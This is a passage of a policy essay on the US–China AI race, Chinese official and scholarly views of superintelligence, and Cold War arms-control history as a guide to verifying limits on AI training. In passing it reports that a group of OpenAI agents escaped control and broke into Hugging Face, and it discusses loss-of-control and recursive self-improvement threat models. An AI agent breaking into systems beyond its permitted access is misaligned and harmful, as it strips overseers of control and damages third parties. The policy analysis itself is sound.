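Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". One country can have the best model while the other has the best robots, or the most factories that use AI. Drones need minerals, motors and trained crews as well as software. A lead matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, and Bauschard finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of how a better model would do this.

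Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning in one part of the essay that AI may escape human control and treating it in another as an obedient instrument of the Chinese state. This charge is only half right, because Amodei presents these as alternatives in which China either loses control of AI or keeps control and dominates. But the same alternatives apply to the United States, whose companies had just lost control of a group of agents. Amodei needs a reason to think American companies would be safer, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence against that.

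A policy paper that Anthropic published in May 2026 comes closest to a full reply. Anthropic argues that the countries leading in AI can shape the rules and norms that govern it, so an authoritarian lead could do lasting harm without a war. It points to computing power as the mechanism, since computing power is the most important ingredient in building leading models and democracies currently have far more of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports the paper's forecast that the Chinese company Huawei's total computing capacity would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

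Anthropic could add two stronger points. First, Bauschard accepts that a Chinese system able to attack American weapons and infrastructure would be a serious strategic advantage if no American system could stop it. Cyberattacks need few factories, so most objections about minerals and motors don't apply to them. Second, a government that waits for proof may act too late, since early action worked better in Sytsma's simulations.

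These points justify preventing a large Chinese lead, but they don't show that one is likely. The figures on computing power suggest that it is unlikely, at least while export controls work. If compute is decisive and the United States has nine times as much as China, Amodei has less reason to fear that a moderate slowdown would let China pull ahead. The points also don't justify seeking an overwhelming American lead, which could frighten China into acting first. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI.

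### Who promoted the race

Transformer argues that AI companies sold Washington the idea of a race with China because it served their interests. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the company would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, claimed in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

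Some of the people making the argument also profited from it. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large defence contracts. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Helberg advised Palantir's chief executive. These interests are a good reason to check what companies claim about China, but they don't show that the claims are false. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also supported some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy.

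Defenders can answer that China prompted the alarm. In 2017 its government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence circles reacted at once. Feith adds that China has excellent engineers, enormous energy resources and a government able to mobilise them. The companies disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, while Nvidia calls them "misguided" and argues that the United States wins by sharing its technology. Some companies also give up business. Chhabra testified that Anthropic refuses to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world.

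The disagreement between Anthropic and Nvidia is evidence against a single coordinated campaign. It also shows how easily companies can use the race to argue for opposite policies, each of which suits the company proposing it. Calls for restraint can be self-interested too. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei proposed slowing the race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public.

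The race is a particularly poor argument against ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that such rules would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. A country that could otherwise train a model ten times the size of its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times the size under them. That calculation covers tests and paperwork, but a slowdown lasting years would reduce the lead far more.

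Whether the companies exaggerated also depends on what China is trying to build. Its 2017 plan set a goal of leadership in AI, which could mean building superintelligence or using AI widely in factories and hospitals. American texts, some of them written by people with a product to sell, are poor evidence of which China intends.

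## Chinese strategy writing on decisive advantage

Most Chinese government policy on AI concerns its use in factories, hospitals and public services. This could mean that China isn't trying to build superintelligence, or only that it isn't trying yet. Chinese texts on the subject differ in authority as much as American ones do. Xi Jinping and the State Council, China's cabinet, set policy. Communist Party journals explain that policy to officials and sometimes try out new ideas. Scholars and company leaders give their own views. The state controls publishing, but the leadership doesn't necessarily share the opinions it allows to be printed.

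### Plans and speeches

The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan called for AI with "high explainability and strong generalization capabilities". The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, takes this phrase to mean that general intelligence was already a core research aim. But AI researchers use "generalization" to mean a model's ability to handle data it hasn't seen before, which even a system that only reads X-rays needs. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi urged scientists to explore the frontiers of AI and seek "transformative, disruptive breakthroughs". Xi evidently wanted China to lead in research, but that is a very different goal from building AI that designs its own successors.

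The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation in 2017 but no longer is, because the 2026 Five-Year Plan treats the term as separate from general-purpose large models. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University takes the opposite view, writing in a Tsinghua University collection that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026). ChinaTalk has the better argument about the wording, because planners would be unlikely to list the same technology twice. But a line in a five-year plan can lead to funding for some laboratories without committing the country to a race.

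The "AI Plus" policy of 2025, which adds AI to existing industries and services, is easier to interpret. Yang Jianlei explains in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?"), published in the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* in 2026, that officials are to deepen and extend the policy under the new Five-Year Plan. The plan depends on China's data, its complete range of industries and the many places where it can use AI. Lu describes the approach as building "general-purpose infrastructure", in which the state connects computing centres and opens up uses for AI without relying entirely on one technical breakthrough. These policies are about applications, although Lu thinks they could eventually lead to AGI too.

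Xi's recent speeches are broader. In 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, a remark quoted in Zhang Xin's Global Times article *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* ("How to Keep Hold of the Initiative in AI Governance"). At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he posed four questions, beginning with how people should get along with machines once machines start to think. He also made four proposals, which were to keep AI open, keep it safe and controllable, let civilisations learn from each other, and improve global governance. On a visit to Washington in September, he said that "AI must be kept under human control" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). His first question in Shanghai goes beyond applications, but none of the four proposals mentions self-improving AI or a decisive lead.

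Other officials worry more about what people will do with AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that Chen did not mention human extinction. His greatest concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could undermine social stability, followed by cyberattacks. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Halter, 2026) concludes that the Party worries most about its hold on politics. A party with that worry has a strong motive to use AI for surveillance and censorship, but it would also have more to lose than most governments from a system nobody could control.

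### Intelligentized warfare

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI is used throughout, from drones and reconnaissance to logistics and command. Qi Haotian, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, writes that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization". The PLA is supposed to be basically modern by 2035 and world-class by mid-century. These targets were set before ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence of when the PLA expects AGI, but they fit a long programme of re-equipment better than a short, rapid push.

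Qi describes the effects of AI at three levels. On the battlefield, it speeds up intelligence processing and shortens the delay between spotting a target and firing at it. In a larger campaign, it combines reports from many sources and helps commanders coordinate different services. Neither of these applications needs AGI.

At the level of national strategy, Qi's argument is close to the American idea of a strategic monopoly. Better reconnaissance and strike systems could let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, which would make disarming it "a possibility and a temptation". A weaker side that doubted its weapons would survive might feel it had to use them or lose them. Qi's argument does not depend on superintelligence. Part of the remedy Qi suggests is a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

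Qi fears that the two countries could "win the race but lose security", because each treats the other's deployments as a reason to spend more. The warning suggests that some Chinese scholars understand the danger of a military race. It is weaker evidence about the PLA's plans, because the collection grew out of a dialogue with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and was written partly to encourage cooperation.

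### The warning in *Qiushi*

In November 2026 an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, described the danger in much the same terms as I. J. Good and later Western writers. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI "may develop goals inconsistent with human expectations", and there may even be "major safety risks that threaten human survival".

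*Qiushi* gives the author's name but no post or institution. Party publications often print articles under pen names, and Qing Yuan may be one.

The warning comes last in a list of cross-border risks, after deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that leave commanders less time to decide. Qing Yuan also refers to self-improvement elsewhere, writing that advanced AI agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution" and that traditional assessments cannot easily predict the limits of their abilities. Such agents are quite different from the AI in AI Plus, which helps factories find defects.

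The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants better monitoring and emergency response, red lines that nobody may cross, and AI that always remains under human control. To build trust, Qing Yuan proposes that countries cooperate first on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which is a strange place to start if the threat to human survival is real. Qing Yuan would also leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and doesn't call for slower development.

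Analysts disagree about whether the passage signals a change of policy. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers read 智能爆发 more loosely as "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than rapid progress. That reading would weaken the link to Good's argument, but not the claim that AI could form unintended goals and endanger humanity.

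On 27 November the journal's website published a digest, *Qiushi* Online's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"), which repeats the passage word for word. A companion piece, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a Fair and Reasonable System of Global AI Governance Together"), repeats the remedies, again with no call to slow down. The repetition shows that the editors chose the wording deliberately, but it doesn't show that the leadership agrees, as the same words from Xi or the State Council would. The article also came out three days before Xi met President Trump, which is consistent with either a real change of mind or simply a wish to look responsible.

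*Qiushi*'s website had already discussed losing control of AI. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?") (2026), which cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people lose control completely. Zhong also reported the scepticism of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, but sided with those who consider the risk real. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety, and insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer. Amodei has the same fear about Chinese projects, and he doesn't want his own country to stop either.

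### A tool or another mind

Chinese writers differ on what AI is. In *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang calls it a new "production tool" and says that people don't really want to develop another kind of mind. Yang warns that panic about machines replacing people, or blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic misjudgement. An official who accepted this argument would find it hard to take superintelligence seriously as either a prize or a threat.

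In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the Questions of Our Time on AI"), published in the Party journal *Qunzhong* in 2026, Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, asks how people can stay in charge of something cleverer than they are. Tang thinks AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds. Tang finds that it currently lacks intuition and moral feeling, but leaves open whether it always will. In *A Grand Global Collaboration*, David Daokui Li, a former member of China's monetary policy committee, and Wu go further and want humanity to treat AI as an "emerging civilization".

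The clearest argument against racing to build superintelligence appeared in January 2026 in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. In Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"), the commentator Peng Fei interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. China Daily published excerpts in English in *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng regards AGI as a tool with intelligence close or equal to a human's, but thinks superintelligence would be more like a living being whose thoughts people often couldn't understand.

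Zeng doubts that training AI on people's feedback on its answers, today's main way of teaching it human values, would work on a superintelligence. A superintelligence's abilities could make even small differences between its goals and human values catastrophic. Zeng therefore wants safety to come first, opposes an "arms race", and concludes that slowing down a little is better than risking something irreversible. A single country might build the first superintelligence, but countries would have to work together to make it safe for everyone.

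In *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* ("The Idiotic Logic of China's AI Great Leap Forward"), Fang (2026), a hostile critic of Beijing, claimed in October that nobody in China could debate whether AI might wipe out humanity. The People's Daily interview had already shown that this was overstated, and the *Qiushi* article showed it again six weeks later. But an interview with an expert doesn't commit the government to a position, and China Daily added that the views were not necessarily its own. When American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee.

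### Winning by wide adoption

*China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay by Di Dongsheng, describes how China could become dominant without building superintelligence first. Di, a professor at Renmin University, often talks with government officials. He compares Americans to a Daoist seeking immortality, because they hope that a large model will suddenly become enlightened and master every field. He compares China to an experienced craftsman who improves one trade at a time. His examples include a laboratory that runs biology experiments around the clock and two robot arms that can make a thousand drinks a day.

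Di's plan for winning abroad borrows Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". Chinese companies would offer cheap, open models to developing countries, with help from state subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure. Di wants them to take market share quickly, "even at a loss if necessary". Victory would eventually depend on who could process the data of billions of people and who could attract and keep the best talent.

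Di's plan is also a bid for dominance, and it relies on the feedback between use and quality that Sytsma modelled. Yang describes the same cycle, in which AI becomes "smarter the more it is used". That feedback alone almost never produced an overwhelming lead in Sytsma's simulations, so if Di's plan succeeded, it would probably give China a great deal of trade and influence, but not the power to disarm the United States.

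Di thinks the American AI boom is a bubble that will peak between 2026 and 2030 and then burst, and that AI may keep approaching the singularity without reaching it. Di wrote before the mathematical results of autumn 2026 and the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so the essay is better evidence of what Chinese strategists thought in 2025 than of what they would do after seeing that progress.

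### Self-improvement in the laboratories

The people building China's leading models talk openly about AGI. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and the model developer Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, the speakers included Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie; the head of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. One of the speakers, Tencent's Yao Shunyu, used to work at OpenAI.

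Some company leaders also want AI to improve itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese AI companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Zeng similarly distinguishes a tool about as capable as a person from something far more capable.

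This view offers less protection than it seems to. A company that automates its research to save money or catch up with Anthropic could start an intelligence recursion without aiming for superintelligence. "Fully self-training" may only mean that a model produces its own training data and exercises, while people still choose the method and judge the result. But if Zhipu means that the model does all of this itself, the company is pursuing the capability that Barnett thinks governments should stop first.

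According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese scientists don't share Silicon Valley's expectation that AI will improve itself in a rapid explosion driven by software alone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that developers in Wuhan expect AGI to emerge from systems that learn from the full range of human activity. Using AI would then be part of how it improves. So a city that fills its factories and public offices with AI may be trying to make its economy more productive, to build AGI, or both.

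### How Chinese writers see American aims

Chinese writers usually accuse the United States of trying to contain China and control the world's technology. They seldom accuse it of preparing to disarm China with superintelligence. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University divides American policy into three stages. In the first, the Trump administration restricted particular companies. In the second, the Biden administration restricted the chips and equipment that China would need to build leading models. In the third, the second Trump administration also wants the rest of the world to depend on American AI, which is close to how David Sacks described winning.

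In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance", 2026), Zhou Li argues that Washington is using Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build computing centres, to consolidate its advantage. Zhou points to talks about putting roughly 5% of leading AI companies' shares into a vehicle chosen by the government, and contrasts this with Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. Qing Yuan complains about repeated export controls and small clubs of countries that exclude the developing world.

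Of these writers, Di comes closest to the American idea of a decisive advantage. Di explains that Americans hope to reach the singularity first and then deliver a "dimension reduction strike", a phrase from Liu Cixin's science fiction for an advanced civilisation crushing a weaker one. But Di treats this hope as a comforting illusion. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports similar doubts from Jiang Yuhao, who argues that calling AI "Super Intelligence" won't make it raise productivity outside the technology industry, and that today's models are good mainly at explicit, repetitive work. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 count against this last claim, because they were explicit but hardly repetitive.

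If officials share these doubts, they have little reason to attack an American superintelligence project, because they wouldn't expect the project to succeed. The doubts make an early war less likely than *The Manhattan Trap* suggests, but they could disappear quickly if American AI began to produce military breakthroughs.

None of these Chinese authors threatens to sabotage an American AI project or responds to mutual assured AI malfunction, the American proposal that states deter one another by threatening such sabotage. The closest discussion is *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting Past the Trap of Nuclear Analogies"), by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025). It argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons overlook how differently AI works, and that a Cold War framework leaves out every country except China and the United States. The first objection could also apply to the comparison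 between mutual assured AI malfunction and nuclear deterrence. Cai wants rules against using AI to attack power grids, hospitals and nuclear facilities, which might rule out some forms of sabotage.

Governments rarely publish plans for sabotage, so the absence of such plans in Chinese writing doesn't mean that China has none. The absence matters more for deterrence, because a threat can only deter a government that knows about it.

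### Is China racing?

On one reading, Beijing wants economic strength through wide adoption of AI and isn't racing for superintelligence. AI Plus and Chinese companies' habit of publishing model weights both fit this reading, since a country seeking a decisive lead would be unlikely to give its best models to its rivals. In an introduction to Di's essay, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes that China's leadership has so far seemed to favour using AI for specific purposes. She adds that Xi has an almost messianic belief in AI's ability to solve China's problems.

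On the other reading, Beijing would race once it believed a decisive advantage was possible. The Wire China says it is a misconception that China's focus on deployment shows the country is "not AGI-pilled". Cai likewise insists that valuing applications "does not mean abandoning frontier innovation". The focus on applications may also reflect a shortage of chips, since a country with far less computing power than its rival would be wise to emphasise applications whatever its long-term aims. Yang admits that China still depends on others for the high-end chips used in training.

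The two readings agree on most of what China is doing now but differ on what it would do if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence would bring dominance. In the trust dilemma from *The Manhattan Trap*, that belief would make winning alone more valuable to Beijing, so it would need much more confidence in American restraint before holding back. Chinese writers' doubts about superintelligence are therefore evidence of how much Beijing values such a victory now, but only weak evidence of how much it would value one later.

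How the state uses its chips would be more informative than more articles. If officials made companies pool their best chips for a few enormous training runs, leaving fewer for factories and hospitals, that would be hard to explain as economic policy. It would be even stronger evidence if the resulting models were kept secret and used heavily for AI research.

Secrecy alone would be weaker evidence that Beijing wants superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes two ways Beijing might respond to very capable models. It might license them only after checking their ability to carry out cyberattacks, or it might have companies share breakthrough models with ministries and large firms before releasing them. Either response would reduce openness, but a government could do both because it was worried about hackers.

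The United States could also test China's intentions by offering a limit on automated AI research that left ordinary uses of AI alone. If China only wanted to put AI to use, it would give up little by accepting. But it might still refuse because it distrusted the inspectors, or because the United States kept its export controls and China feared remaining behind. And a government that would later race to build superintelligence might gladly accept now, while it still thought superintelligence was a fantasy. The offer would reveal less about China's intentions than its supporters might hope, but it could secure an agreement before those intentions changed.

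## The historical record of weapons given up and weapons kept

Sceptics of arms control argue that rivals limit only the weapons they don't much want. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, rejects the idea that hostile states would limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. If that is right, governments that believe superintelligence would be decisive will never agree to forgo it. Three Cold War attempts to limit weapons help test this argument.

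### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up under a scheme drafted by a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the group didn't think inspections alone would be enough, so it proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the scheme collapsed.

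Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher. Violators would face swift punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only in the later stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could abandon the process halfway and lose little, after the Soviet Union had already revealed its secrets.

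Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, enforcement measures would follow, and the veto would remain. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to compromise over the next six months. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

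In the negotiations over the Baruch Plan, the American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the first risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Stalin was close to having a bomb and would not accept a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. An AI agreement that made China open its data centres before American companies stopped training would have the same weakness as the Baruch Plan.

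But one failure can't show that the bomb was too valuable to give up. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed for other reasons too, including growing distrust and both governments' use of the talks for propaganda. The American monopoly also brought less power than one might expect. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first took a hard line, but he came to support international control after finding that the bomb didn't help in negotiations with the Soviet Union.

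Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, which makes it harder to control than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons add little more security once a state can retaliate after any attack, so a follower can be nearly as secure as the leader with a smaller arsenal.

### Two treaties from 1972

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. His advisers considered such weapons unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. In announcing the decision, Nixon also warned that the weapons could have "potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. Many people now fear similarly uncontrollable consequences from AI.

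The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly inside institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and admitted the truth only in 1992.

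The United States gave up something it thought it didn't need, which supports the sceptics. The Soviet case shows that a state may sign a ban on a weapon it values and keep the weapon anyway. The Soviet Union did not give it up even after the leak, despite the danger to its own citizens.

Missile defence was closer to a capability that promises dominance. A country with a reliable shield could attack first and then block whatever missiles its victim had left. Each superpower feared that the other would build one, and each could respond by adding missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty therefore prohibited nationwide defences. It allowed each country two sites of up to 100 interceptors, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes the Nixon administration's motives as a mixture of disarmament, stability and American advantage.

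Each side checked the other's compliance mainly by satellite, which is how the United States discovered a large radar in Siberia that the Soviet Union later admitted was a violation. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States left it in 2002. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the Bush administration wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea.

The United States and the Soviet Union had both spent heavily on missile defence, so they were limiting something they valued when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. But they also had good reason to doubt that it would work, since an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. The United States withdrew in 2002, once it had more faith in the technology and less fear of Russia. Governments might likewise accept limits on superintelligence while they doubt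 that anyone can build it, then abandon those limits when building it seems feasible.

### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put less weight on how much states value a weapon. Rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though doing so could save them money. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could prove it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere. But an inspection that proves a base has no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack the base.

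An agreement that relies on inspections therefore has to meet two requirements. The chance of detecting a violation must be high enough to deter cheating. Call the lowest sufficient level τ<sub>min</sub>. But inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Call the highest safe level τ<sub>max</sub>. An agreement is possible only if

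τ<sub>min</sub> ≤ τ<sub>max</sub>

Suppose it takes at least a 60% chance of detection to deter cheating, but inspections that give more than a 40% chance would expose the inspected country's defences. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. If satellites and spies already give a 60% chance, the two sides can make an agreement without inspectors.

Monitoring must be more likely to detect cheating if cheating is quick or brings a large advantage. A ban on all nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few hidden bombs would matter much more if nobody else had any.

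The theory implies that rivals could always reach an agreement, however decisive the weapon, if inspections revealed violations and nothing else. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. Until then, both sides would save the cost of the race. So the most valuable weapons need not be the hardest to give up. In practice, though, detection takes time, and fast recursive self-improvement would make even a short delay dangerous.

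Iraq shows how inspections can fail. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared for his regime, with good reason, since the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. China's leaders also worry about their hold on power, and might refuse inspections for that reason even if they were not cheating.

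The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can make a weapons ban verifiable while protecting military secrets. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without learning the technical details of permitted ones.

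Coe and Vaynman chose Iraq, the years between the world wars and the Cold War because the settings differ so much. Arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but there are only a few, and Coe and Vaynman picked them to illustrate a theory they already had.

### Telling military and civilian uses apart

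Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, cover far more ground. They examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, and divided some of them into periods to give 29 episodes. They classified each by two variables:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If this is hard, states need closer monitoring.
- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is everywhere, inspectors are more likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement.

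| Military use easy to recognise? | Widely used? | Episodes | Examples | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements with few obstacles |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, often narrow or with intrusive inspections |
| No | Yes | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

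Vaynman and Volpe call the last category the "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because nobody can verify it properly. Space technology entered the dead zone in the 1970s, when talks on banning anti-satellite weapons began to fail. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted the shuttle wasn't a weapon but couldn't find a way to prove it.

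A technology can also become easier to control. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military rockets were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on open launch pads. The two sides then agreed to limit their missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe point to the visible difference between the rockets. Both probably helped, but the second explanation is more useful for AI because governments can choose how companies build and arrange their data centres.

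Vaynman and Volpe could have fitted some of their categories to the outcomes, since they move rockets to a different category shortly before the first agreement to limit them, though an American intelligence estimate from 1971 supports the change. Their choice of technologies is a bigger problem for applying the results to AI. They left out technologies that only improve weapons, such as electricity, partly because states would gain little by limiting them. They now compare AI to electricity, so their rule would exclude it. But if superintelligence could destroy the country that built it, states would gain much more by limiting it than by limiting electricity.

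### Where large-scale training fits

Vaynman and Volpe apply their theory to AGI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in the dead zone and argue that a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI would fail. Its inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, and might discover weaknesses throughout a country's armed forces and economy. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft.

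This objection is convincing against a ban on military AI, but weaker against a limit on the size of training runs. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose applies to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors wouldn't need to know what a model was for. Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar option from the 1920s and 1930s, when countries could have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, but would have lost their cars and lorries too. A limit on all large training runs would likewise make inspection easier by sacrificing civilian benefits.

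Inspectors would still need to tell forbidden training from permitted work. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and the building looks the same from outside either way. Data centres also hold confidential data from banks, hospitals and ministries. Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence from the public to avoid helping competitors, and no company would willingly show such material to inspectors from a rival state.

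Governments could reduce this problem by confining large training runs to dedicated buildings. As with nuclear technology, inspectors would still have to examine the training closely, but they could do so without seeing much else. A device like the INF sensor might show the size of a training run without revealing the model, if both governments trusted the device.

Automated AI research falls firmly in the dead zone once systems can do it, because writing code and analysing results look like ordinary commercial use.

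Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", whose members would make military AI recognisable with digital watermarks or special hardware. This might make an AI arms race less secretive, but it wouldn't stop anyone from automating AI research or building superintelligence. The proposal also depends on the dominance argument being wrong, since Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel could work only if the first country to reach AGI gained no massive advantage that let it eliminate its adversaries.

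Their earlier paper suggested regulating how states use a technology instead of whether they have it. The drawback, as they admit, is that others can respond only after the damage is done. Responding afterward may be tolerable for drone attacks, but it would be little use against an irreversible loss of control.

### Battleships and the sceptics' claim

The claim that states give up only weapons they don't value can become circular, because whenever a state gives up a weapon, a sceptic can say the state never valued it. A fair test needs evidence from before the agreement of how much the state valued the weapon.

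Battleships pass that test. In the early 1920s, navies regarded them as the decisive weapon at sea, and the United States, Britain and Japan were spending heavily on new ones. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the three countries scrapped many ships, largely stopped building battleships for ten years and accepted a total tonnage ratio of 5:5:3. Coe and Vaynman find that this treaty and its 1930 successor, signed in London, restrained competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, which is strong evidence against the sceptics. An analysis in War on the Rocks likewise finds that arms control is possible when relations between states are tense.

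The naval treaties needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, partly because an aircraft factory could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Britain also feared that inspections would reveal how few military supplies it had.

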